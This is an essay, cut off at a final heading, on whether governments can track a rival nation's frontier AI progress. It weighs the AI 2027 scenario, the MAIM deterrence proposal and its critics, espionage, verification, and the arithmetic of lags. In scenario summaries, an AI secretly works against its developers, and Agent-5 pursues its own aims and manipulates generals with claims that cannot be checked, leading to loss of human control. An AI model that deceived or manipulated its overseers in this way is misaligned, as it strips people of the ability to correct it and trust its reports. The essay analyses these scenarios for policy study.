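# How well governments can track a rival nation's frontier AI progress

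## What AI takeover scenarios assume governments know

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence have to judge each other's progress from outside. They are most interested in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies in the United States and China build these models. Officials in each country want to know how good the other's best model is, how fast it is improving, and whether theft contributed to it. How much of this they can find out is an important open question.

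In several detailed stories of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and end up running the world, the gap between rivals is a known number of months. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a forecast in story form published after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, safety staff at the leading American company find signs in September 2027 that their newest AI is secretly working against them. They want to stop using it and go back to an older one. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese company is "just two months behind". In October, a committee of company and government representatives hears the same figure before voting on what to do. The vote is 6–4 to carry on in the ending where humanity loses control, and 6–4 to slow down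 in the ending where humans stay in charge.

The committee's decision therefore depends heavily on an intelligence estimate of China's progress. It could spend months checking if it believed that China was a year behind, but it would have no lead left to protect if it believed that China had already caught up.

### What there is to know, and how agencies find it out

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, is the easiest thing to count, either in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the scenario's supplements, converts AI chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the standard high-end chip of 2024, and ignores chips less than about a quarter as efficient.

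Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and test. Unreleased models are those a developer has built and may use internally but has not offered to the public. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that get more ability out of the same compute, and they take up very little space. Romeo Dean's other supplement, *Security Forecast* (2025), treats the most important ten kilobytes of text from the past month, a few printed pages, as what a company must protect. The weights are about two terabytes, some two billion times the size of the one kilobyte that a thief would need to take to get a tenth of that text. An employee could probably memorize one kilobyte.

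The lag is the time between one country's best model reaching a level of ability and the other country's best model reaching it. Its length can differ by months depending on whether one compares released models or the models companies hold internally. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, about a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI presumably had something about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out. The scenario's figures for China refer to the lag between internal models, which is much harder to observe than the lag between releases.

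Intelligence agencies have four main ways to learn about a rival's AI progress. They recruit or coerce human sources. They intercept communications and break into networks. They buy or take satellite images, which show buildings and power lines but not what the chips inside are computing. They also read open sources, such as research papers, company announcements, procurement records and published models. In the United States, this work falls to the intelligence community, 18 agencies and organisations that include the CIA and the NSA.

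### What each side knows in the story

In *AI 2027*, the leading American AI company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. China has three million H100-equivalents of AI compute, twice as many as a year earlier and about 12% of the world total. The increase consists of about 450,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, 800,000 from Huawei and 250,000 of legal imports. The Chinese government then begins to merge the country's AI research into one effort around DeepCent, and builds a guarded site for it at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

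Chinese intelligence has had people inside OpenBrain for years. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. Only about 200 OpenBrain staff, some 50 US officials and the Chinese spies fully know what it can do. In February, the company briefs the National Security Council and the Pentagon. Chinese leaders also recognise the model's importance and order the theft of its weights. An automated monitor at OpenBrain flags an unusual transfer, and company leaders tell the White House. The signs of a state operation are "unmistakable". The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little immediate damage because the Chinese site has closed its outside connections.

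By May the US agencies are confident that they would know in advance if China were preparing a second theft on that scale. But one spy inside OpenBrain is still passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing. The Americans catch this last spy in August by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, but by then China has learned the abilities and design of the next model, Agent-3, and the plans for Agent-4. At this point DeepCent is two months behind. AI makes its algorithmic research 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times for the Americans. China has 10% of the world's compute, while US companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%.

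*AI 2027* splits into two endings after a vote on whether to slow AI development at OpenBrain, the leading US company. In the race ending, the lag of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, grows to three months by November 2027. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its whole lead by December, then pulls ahead again because it has more compute. By February 2028 in that ending, AI multiplies the pace of AI research by 200 at OpenBrain and 150 at DeepCent.

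The scenario's assumption about what governments know is of interest even to readers who doubt its dates. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. Two of the forecasters had pushed their dates back during 2025 and then, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had argued for later dates, moved them forward again in early 2026. Slower progress would help intelligence agencies somewhat, since a six-week-old report would have lost less of its value, but it would not show them anything they could not see before.

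### What the narrator knows and what officials know

Only the reader learns most of these figures. No American official in the story counts the smuggled chips, and none receives a report in 2026 that DeepCent is six months behind. The narrator also supplies the multiplier of 10, which comes from an appendix where Dean tabulates both sides' multipliers from December 2024 to December 2027 and notes that the American 25 would have been 27.78 without Chinese sabotage. A scenario needs consistent numbers, but a reader can easily come away thinking that governments would have them too.

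American officials appear to know much less. They know about the theft, and they know enough about Chinese data centres to ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack them. They also believe that DeepCent is two months behind.

The story never explains how the Americans know that DeepCent is two months behind, and Dean's own figures make this rather puzzling. He estimates that ten people with access to DeepCent's most valuable recent research are secretly working for the Americans at the end of 2025, three at the end of 2026, one in April 2027 and none in May. Yet people at OpenBrain cite the two-month lag in September and the committee hears it in October, when most of DeepCent's computing is at a single guarded site with closed connections. Dean counts only well-placed informants, so lesser ones may remain. Analysts could also have estimated the lag, since Washington knows that China took Agent-2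 in February and has some idea of China's chips. But that estimate would have a margin of error, which nobody on the committee asks about, and even a small error matters when the whole lag is two months.

The story explains China's knowledge of OpenBrain better, attributing it to human sources over several years. Opinions collected by Dean give the asymmetry some support. He asked ten participants in an AI security forecasting session in January 2025 how likely it was that a government project with 200 top AI researchers would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even after selection to avoid it. They put the chance at 51% for an American project and about 32% for a Chinese one.

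The scenario's timing for the theft's discovery draws on the same ten people, who put a 46.9% chance on Washington finding out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Ten people is a small sample, but they thought it slightly more likely than not that Washington would still be unaware after a month. Dean adjusted their estimate up slightly, reasoning that the government would be paying closer attention by then, and assumed discovery within four weeks. In the story, discovery takes one morning.

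The size of OpenBrain's lead over China may matter less than the plot of AI 2027 suggests, because people who want to continue can apparently find a reason in either estimate. In October, their argument is that a two-month lead is too small to risk. By November in the race ending, the lead has grown to three months, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders then ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The slowdown ending does bear out the October warning, since OpenBrain loses its lead within about two months of going back to a weaker model, but a real committee would have to decide without knowing whether its estimate was right.

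### Where the story lets governments be wrong

AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes that governments have an incomplete view of AI progress. In May 2027 most US government employees still underestimate the pace, partly because so few people have access to the newest models. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British government doesn't know about Agent-3. For several months, China learns more from its spy inside OpenBrain than Britain does from its agreement with the company. By October, America's allies are furious to learn that the US had been placating them with obsolete models.

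In the scenario, the White House gets briefings from OpenBrain and has its own people on the security team, but it has still been "repeatedly surprised" over the past year by how fast AI is moving. This fits poorly with the two-month figure, which assumes that a government that keeps misjudging a San Francisco company trying to keep it informed can place a sealed Chinese project to within weeks. Judging the speed of progress is not quite the same as judging the gap between two projects, but both require knowing what the newest models can do.

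The sharpest doubts come in the slowdown ending, in a passage on how the two countries might check each other's compliance with a treaty. Of four options, Kokotajlo and colleagues call spies, hacking and satellites the "most vulnerable", since a country might train a model on a hidden server under tight security. If the two-month estimate had any basis, it must have come from much the same methods. The most reliable option would be a complete shutdown of AI chips, with inspectors on site, but even then each side would assume that the other had kept a few hidden clusters.

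In the race ending, the US military relies by 2028 on OpenBrain's latest system, Agent-5, which has aims of its own. Agent-5 convinces the generals that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same case about the US in Beijing. Each government now learns about the other from an AI adviser whose claims it cannot check. The story leaves open whether the reports are accurate when the AIs first make them, but a year later, after both governments have acted on them, both countries have large numbers of new weapons.

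### Other scenarios

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld of the AI Futures Project, also states lags exactly. In it, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, and both enter 2027 exactly one month behind it. These companies are in the same country, so they might well know more about each other than Washington knows about DeepCent. But an earlier estimate of the gap between American companies seems to have been too large. *AI 2027* had put OpenBrain's rivals, including American ones, three to nine months behind. When the AI Futures Project looked back at 2025, it judged that the leading US companies had been within about two months of one another. Both stories come from the same organisation, so the second is weak evidence that anyone else reasons this way.

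Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published two scenarios for 2028 about whether the United States keeps its lead over China. They are policy arguments from a company with a stake in the outcome, not takeover stories, but they too start from a confident view of the rival. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones only because of talented staff, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. To support that claim, Anthropic would have to know how the Chinese models were made as well as how good they are.

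*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, relies much less on spying than the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and researchers have to make their ideas public. Much of what each side knows about the other therefore comes from rules that both accept. In the discussion under the announcement, one reader proposed keeping the research secret and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments could probably still build covert projects and run very powerful systems without the other knowing.

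### Five separate claims

The assumption that governments will know how far ahead they are covers several kinds of knowledge, and a state might have some without the others. For example, it might count its rival's chips accurately but have no idea what the rival is doing with them.

1. A government can know its rival's compute: how many AI chips the rival has, where they are, and what share its leading developer gets. Dean's estimate for China rests on public information that he calls "scarce and uncertain". For late 2024 he starts with the four largest Chinese technology companies, at about 9% of the world's AI compute, and assumes that Chinese users also have half of another 9% that sits outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. That makes about 14%. If the right share were none, the total would be 9%, and if it were all, 18%.

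2. It can know the ability of the rival's best model, including a model that the rival has not released. The two-month lag in the story is a claim of this kind. Compute alone cannot establish it, because two developers with the same chips may get very different results from them.

3. It can know the rival's methods. In the story China learns the design of Agent-3 this way, and the knowledge comes from a person. Washington never shows any comparable knowledge of DeepCent's methods.

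4. It can know what the rival has stolen. This takes two discoveries, that a theft happened and who was behind it, and the President in the story needs both before he can retaliate. An undetected theft would also spoil the estimate of ability, since the rival could jump ahead without adding a single chip.

5. It can know all this in time to act. Beijing's last report on OpenBrain arrives in August 2027, and in September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which speeds up algorithmic research about 50-fold. A report that was accurate when the source sent it may describe a model that OpenBrain has already replaced. The same demand lies behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance: a state that learned of the bid only after it had succeeded would have nothing left to deter.

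## The case that states can follow a rival closely

Some strategists believe that governments can already see a good deal of each other's AI progress, and could see more if they tried. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which can work only if states see a rival's bid for dominance coming, so the three have to be fairly optimistic about observability, meaning how far one state can see another's AI progress from outside.

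In the post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks (2025) advised the United States against an "AI Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, arguing that rival states would wreck it: "Its datacenters would be easy to detect and target." Six months later, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote that intelligence agencies hardly need a reason to watch a competitor's AI work.

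### What MAIM needs states to see

MAIM starts from the fear that if only one country had superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task), that country might find a way to dominate its rivals despite their nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the AI instead, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Either way, other states have a motive to stop the project.

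Suppose one state bids for dominance anyway. For Hendrycks and Khoja, the clearest case is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. Rivals detect the bid and escalate gradually. They might begin with covert operations that spoil training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack the data centres as a last resort. A state that expects this response will hold back, or at least choose less alarming methods.

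Being able to observe a rival matters for more than detection. A government that wants to respond in steps has to judge how serious the rival's bid is and, later, whether its own sabotage worked. Deterrence also depends on the rival believing it is being watched, because leaders who think they can hide a project have little reason to give it up.

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect, because a country can see the missiles coming. MAIM requires states to act before superintelligence exists. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

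But MAIM also needs less information than the officials in *AI 2027* had. A state only needs to know that a rival has crossed, or is about to cross, a red line, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the line can be somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The exact threshold is unclear, but no one has yet taken down the US power grid. If the analogy holds, MAIM could work with intelligence that is much too coarse to distinguish a two-month lag from a six-month one.

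### Large, hot buildings

The most concrete argument that states can follow a rival closely is about hardware. Frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of it, in data centres that Hendrycks and Khoja describe as "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground". They are explaining why such sites are open to attack, but the same features make the sites hard to hide. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". That is true of the software, but states can still try to count the machines that run it.

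This argument has some support from people who want a different policy. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an international halt to frontier AI, and they rate the risk of war as high in a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They still judge that visibility is "likely high" at present, because frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips. However, they add that other countries might get no early warning of a dangerous advance if it took only a little further training on an existing model.

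Finding a data centre also does not show how its chips are being used. A government would need to know that to detect intelligence recursion, the activity Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection of data centres as highly feasible, but unlikely to distinguish AI sites from others. Telling one kind of AI work from another would be harder still. One commenter on Hendrycks's post imagined a cluster of chips down a mine, and asked how an outsider could know whether it was still being used to catch up with ChatGPT or had begun to make discoveries beyond any human researcher.

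### Weak company security

Spies inside a company could find out how capable its unreleased models are. Hendrycks and Khoja write that security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax", which leaves their information "robustly accessible to well-resourced nations". If so, a foreign agency may be able to read a developer's own test results instead of guessing a model's ability from the size of a data centre. The case that states can follow a rival closely depends heavily on this claim, but Hendrycks and Khoja state it as an observation and give no examples.

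Hendrycks gives reasons to expect American labs' weak security to last. Many of their researchers have backgrounds and family in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance. Protecting secrets against a determined superpower would also take time and money that the labs need to compete. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore puts more weight on stopping terrorists and rogue insiders than on stopping the best state hackers.

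Barnett and Scher argue that mutual sabotage can restrain states only if security is strong enough to stop non-state groups from stealing AI systems but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress, which is an unusual goal for a security team. A spy who can read a company's test results may well be able to copy its methods too, in which case spying also shortens the spying country's lag. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived.

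The weakness may also disappear as AI improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that a leading project could use so many AIs to fix bugs that it would resist even a top-priority state operation. They are discussing sabotage, but the same defences would presumably keep out spies. Governments would then lose their best source of information just when knowing about the models mattered most.

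Hendrycks's details are about American labs, so they mostly support the idea that Beijing can watch American companies and give much less support to the idea that Washington can watch Chinese ones. The forecasters Dean consulted for *AI 2027* also thought an American project was more likely than a Chinese one to contain a spy or coerced person.

### A job that agencies already have

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think governments could simply fail to pay attention. They say that agencies spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it "even in low-stakes situations", and that many American national security analysts understand what superintelligence would mean. They assume that Chinese analysts are equally alert.

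There is some evidence for this from both the United States and China. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications", a passage the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) singled out as critical. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. They were evidently watching, though they may have overestimated how close the company was to the government.

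A draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on the same motive. It says its monitoring body does not need a self-sufficient intelligence service, since member states are "already strongly incentivized to surveil" anyone close to superintelligence. But it also warns that states may find it difficult to detect clandestine projects, and it calls for legal protection for whistleblowers partly for that reason. A strong motive gets an agency money and staff but does not make a well-guarded project easy to penetrate.

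Even MAIM's advocates wanted better intelligence. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that presented the MAIM paper to a general audience the week it was released, lists "enhancing surveillance of adversary AI programs" among the things the United States must do for MAIM to work.

A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* cited the journalist Robert Wright's point that, if current AI projections are right, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects. The reader wondered whether the apparent lack of sabotage meant that these adversaries were counting on espionage to stay in the race. That is possible, but governments might also be holding back because they see too little to be alarmed, or because they see plenty and do not believe the projections.

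### Inspections by agreement

Where espionage falls short, states could agree to let each other monitor their AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists several methods, including chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such measures to "eventually supplement unilateral espionage". Hendrycks describes one version in which an AI examines a rival's code and reports only yes or no on whether it complies with the rules. A state could accept that check without revealing its algorithmic secrets.

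Arms control offers some precedents. The Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory, and Barnett and Scher suggest that AI powers could agree to something similar. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes doing the same for data centres, to make sure that they have no hidden rooms full of undeclared chips. It also proposes using equipment suppliers' records to find data centres that a government had not declared.

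Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence gives a secretive government a reason to agree to such measures. A state that can already find and damage its rival's data centres can threaten to do so unless the rival accepts inspections. The rival may well accept, since it would like to inspect in return. If it refuses, hardens its sites and ignores repeated warnings, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

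This part of the argument is clever because even concealment becomes evidence. But a developer might harden its sites just to keep out thieves, and outsiders can learn little from a sealed site about how far the work inside has got. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent closes its outside connections, but this doesn't help Washington measure its progress.

The argument also treats visibility as both a condition for MAIM and a result of it. This isn't necessarily circular, because a government that can see only a rival's buildings can threaten them and use the threat to ask for a closer look. But that closer look depends on the rival's consent, so it is poor evidence of what states can find out on their own.

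Actual diplomacy has not got very far. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of the possibilities and limits of such cooperation, came out only in late November 2026. Two months earlier, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but neither step puts inspectors in data centres.

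### The reply to critics

Critics of MAIM object to its reliance on good intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states can see enough, and Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warn of premature attacks by states that have misjudged a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these problems raise the odds of conflict, writing that poor visibility "plausibly would drive states toward early or miscalculated escalation". They answer that states in an unregulated race to superintelligence would see just as little, and would also lack an agreed ladder of responses and the prospect of inspections.

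This is a reasonable defence of the policy, because if governments are going to threaten each other's projects anyway, it is better that they follow known rules. But the defence works equally well if visibility is terrible, so it does not show that states can follow a rival closely, which is the point that matters for takeover scenarios. Poor visibility would also be a problem for MAIM itself, because a state can race without seeing its rival but cannot deter a secret project that it has no prospect of finding.

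### How much of the assumption this supports

The case is strongest for compute, one of the five things that a government might know about its rival. Very large sites are hard to hide, so a government can probably learn where most of them are and roughly how big they are. It is less clear how the government would learn what share of the chips goes to the leading developer.

The view relies on spies getting into companies to learn what unreleased models can do and what methods the rival uses. Its supporters give fair reasons to think spies can do this in the United States, but they assume the same is true in China. The committee in *AI 2027* has a figure in months for the American lead, whereas Barnett and Scher, who think visibility is likely high, still list how to measure that lead among their open research questions.

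Proponents of this view offer no argument that governments would know what a rival had stolen. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work without attribution, but by attribution they mean knowing who carried out an act of sabotage. Barnett and Scher say that states must detect and respond to a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time it needs to secretly pass the permitted level. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly assume that states could find out in time, because they expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence.

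## The case that states will misjudge a rival

Several analysts who take the dangers of an AI race seriously doubt that governments can follow it closely enough to act on what they see. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued this in AI Frontiers in August 2025, five weeks before Hendrycks and Khoja replied to him and other critics. He accepts that the United States and China have strong reasons to watch each other but thinks they will often misjudge each other's progress. He gives four reasons: hardware is a poor guide to AI capability, progress may come in bursts, developers work at many sites, and spying on them can escalate a conflict.

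### What hardware leaves out

MAIM, the regime in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, relies heavily on compute, chips and data centres, which outsiders can observe. Arnold wants agencies to watch these, but he thinks that algorithms, architectures and better ways of learning from data may matter just as much. Advances in any of these could help a developer progress without new buildings. He cites DeepSeek's R1, whose developers attributed much of its low cost to better algorithms.

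*AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. If that is roughly right, a government that knew exactly how many chips its rival had would still be unable to account for about half of the rival's progress.

Arnold also worries about the number of places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, each somewhat decentralised, and several more in Europe. The leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models, which helps American agencies somewhat, but he expects Chinese labs to be much harder to infiltrate than Western ones.

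This is probably the weakest of his four reasons, because few developers have enough compute to build the very best models. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of IAPS, describes compute as currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. An agency can therefore focus on a few labs, but it has to pick the right ones, and the breakthrough might come from a lab it had ranked fifth.

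### No fallout to collect

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, filters on American and British weather aircraft caught the fallout. Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, doubts that the first superintelligence will leave comparable evidence. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (2025), an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that neither side is likely to know when the other has reached superintelligence, or when AI systems have really begun to improve themselves in a loop. He expects recognition to come late and in stages, partly because the system may not match human ideas of what intelligence looks like.

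A developer can keep a model in-house, leaving nothing outside the lab for a rival to collect. Better spying would help with that, but there may also be no single event that marks the arrival of superintelligence. Even a spy with full access to the lab would have to decide whether the system counted as superintelligent, and the people who built it might disagree about that.

If anything, the comparison with fallout makes MAIM look more workable than it is. Air filters picked up fallout only after the Soviet Union had built a bomb, and an AI equivalent would likewise detect a rival's progress too late for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran fits better, since agencies monitoring Iran try to find out how close it is to a bomb it has not yet built.

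### Red lines that nobody can watch

David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks MAIM's major problem is that it lacks a suitable red line. Writing in his own name in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and other states must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

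Abecassis objects that fully automated AI research, the line Hendrycks suggests, is the last sign a rival could react to. He adds that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a developer can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

*AI 2027* illustrates how hard it would be to tell when a rival crosses Hendrycks's line. OpenBrain's research progress multiplier, the speed-up that AI gives to its algorithmic research, is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. In June most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful, yet research would still slow by half without them. Even a reader who has all these numbers would struggle to say in which month OpenBrain crosses the line, and a Chinese analyst would have to infer the numbers first.

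Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, creates other problems. Abecassis notes that models improve broadly, so a model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research, and a ban on one ability would affect the other. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software vulnerabilities, and they can extend a model's abilities after its main training with further training and extra tools. A foreign government faces the same difficulties and has to assess the models from a distance.

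Delaney gives an example of Hendrycks and Khoja's point that a vague red line can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, and Russia is probably more careful as a result. But NATO can see the drone, so only the response is uncertain. With AI, a government is also uncertain about what its rival is doing, and keeping its own threats vague does not help it find out.

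Abecassis also thinks the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, unless a state threatens targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. He says such threats appear to be unprecedented and expects states to resist the blackmail.

### Spying and pretending

A government that catches a spy in one of its labs has no good way to tell whether he was sent to measure the lab's progress or to steal its methods. Arnold recalls that the Cold War superpowers tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying, but that botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalations. He leaves open whether either side would be as tolerant if it thought world dominance was at stake.

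This argument concerns the drawbacks of gathering intelligence rather than its accuracy, but the two are connected. If each side responds to spying with more secrecy and counterespionage, both will know less about each other.

Governments may also lie. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to look less advanced than it is, which would be rational if looking advanced invites sabotage. The United States could do something similar. Wildeford and Delaney list making it hard for an enemy to judge the state of one's AI as an option for a country that rejects MAIM. AI itself could help with the deception. Rehman imagines a system that splices fake images into a satellite feed.

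Pretending to be weak has limits, because AI companies need customers and investors and so have good reason to advertise what they can do. Once a company has released a model, foreigners can test it themselves instead of relying on what anyone says about it. The pretense would work best for unreleased models, which matter most in *AI 2027*.

### Misses and false alarms

An agency can miss a real advance or raise a false alarm about one that has not happened. Arnold gives an example of each.

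In his false-alarm scenario, China stockpiles high-end chips for a nationwide cloud computing service that poses no threat, and the United States wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead. Washington begins sabotage, China retaliates, and the conflict escalates. In his missed-advance scenario, American agencies fail to notice that China has put a powerful new model architecture to use. Washington does nothing, and China reaches superintelligence first.

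Anyone who thinks superintelligence brings permanent dominance will consider missing a real threat far worse than a false alarm. If a government considers a miss ten times as bad, it does better on average to attack whenever it puts the chance of a real threat above one in eleven, or about 9%.

Now suppose that its agencies examine 1,000 suspicious projects, of which 50 are real bids for dominance. They detect 80% of the real bids and raise false alarms over 10% of the harmless projects, which gives 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. About 30% of alarms are correct, well above the 9% threshold, so the government attacks after every alarm, and about 70% of its attacks hit harmless projects. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a government can attack mostly harmless projects without being stupid or badly informed, if it is afraid enough of missing a real bid.

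Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Michael Mazarr of RAND, who criticised MAIM in earlier work with Rehman, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats his and Rehman's warning that the two sides would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

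Better information might not calm everyone down. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's drafts, considers a world in which everyone knows that America will reach superintelligence three months before China. In that world, an accurate estimate might lead China to consider striking American data centres. Uncertainty may sometimes help. Rehman, writing about the nuclear balance, expects chronic doubt to encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but thinks it could also make leaders less willing to strike first.

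The takeover scenarios change how bad each error is relative to the other, because the committee in *AI 2027* is deciding whether to slow down, not whether to attack. If it underestimates DeepCent and slows down, it may lose its lead. If it overestimates DeepCent and carries on, it keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust, which is how humanity loses control in the story. Someone worried mainly about takeover should therefore worry at least as much about overestimating a rival as about underestimating it.

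### What a month is worth

Arnold's point that progress may come in bursts is the strongest objection to a claim like "two months behind". In August 2027 the American multiplier is 25. Under the definition in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), this means that one week of algorithmic research with AI help achieves as much as 25 weeks without it. An error of one calendar month then equals 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. To place a rival's algorithms within one month of ordinary progress, an agency would have to date them to within about 29 hours.

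Kokotajlo and Lifland give a multiplier for each of four milestones, and the last two columns below follow from it.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Ordinary algorithmic progress in one calendar month | Calendar time for one year of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5 | 5 months | about 10 weeks |
| Matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | 25 | 25 months | about 15 days |
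| Vastly better than any human AI researcher | 250 | about 21 years | about 35 hours |
| Vastly better than any human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | about 167 years | about 4 hours |

The bottom rows should not be taken literally, because the multiplier is a relative speed and research runs into diminishing returns. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year with human researchers and would halve every 3.65 days at a multiplier of 100, but perhaps only five to ten times before levelling off. If the leader has reached such a plateau, an error of a month matters much less, though an outsider would have to know about the plateau.

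The multiplier also applies only to algorithms, and new chips arrive at the usual pace however fast the AIs work. Since compute accounts for about half of normal progress, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about 5 times as fast. By the same calculation, a multiplier of 25 makes it about 13 times as fast, so an error of one month still amounts to about 13 months of ordinary progress.

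Even a correct lag is easy to misread. In the story, DeepCent's multiplier on algorithmic progress is 10 in August, the same as OpenBrain's in June, which is consistent with a two-month lag. If OpenBrain's multiplier rose steadily from 10 to 25 over those two months, OpenBrain made about 35 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time. DeepCent, at its own multiplier of 10, would need three and a half months to make the same progress. An official could easily mistake the lag, which measures how long ago OpenBrain was where DeepCent is now, for the time DeepCent would need to reach OpenBrain's current level.

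People usually describe lags much less precisely than this. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, summarised the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50* (2026), by saying that China was "a few months behind" when the committee voted. That is a good summary, but if a briefer used the same words to mean three months and the committee understood two, the one-month difference would equal about two years of ordinary algorithmic research.

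This argument depends on AI speeding up research as much as the scenario assumes. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, asked forecasters about a milder speedup. It asked how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting compute and algorithms together. At that pace, misjudging a rival's position by one month would mean an error of three months' progress at the 2018–2024 rate, which governments could probably tolerate.

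### Whether months are enough

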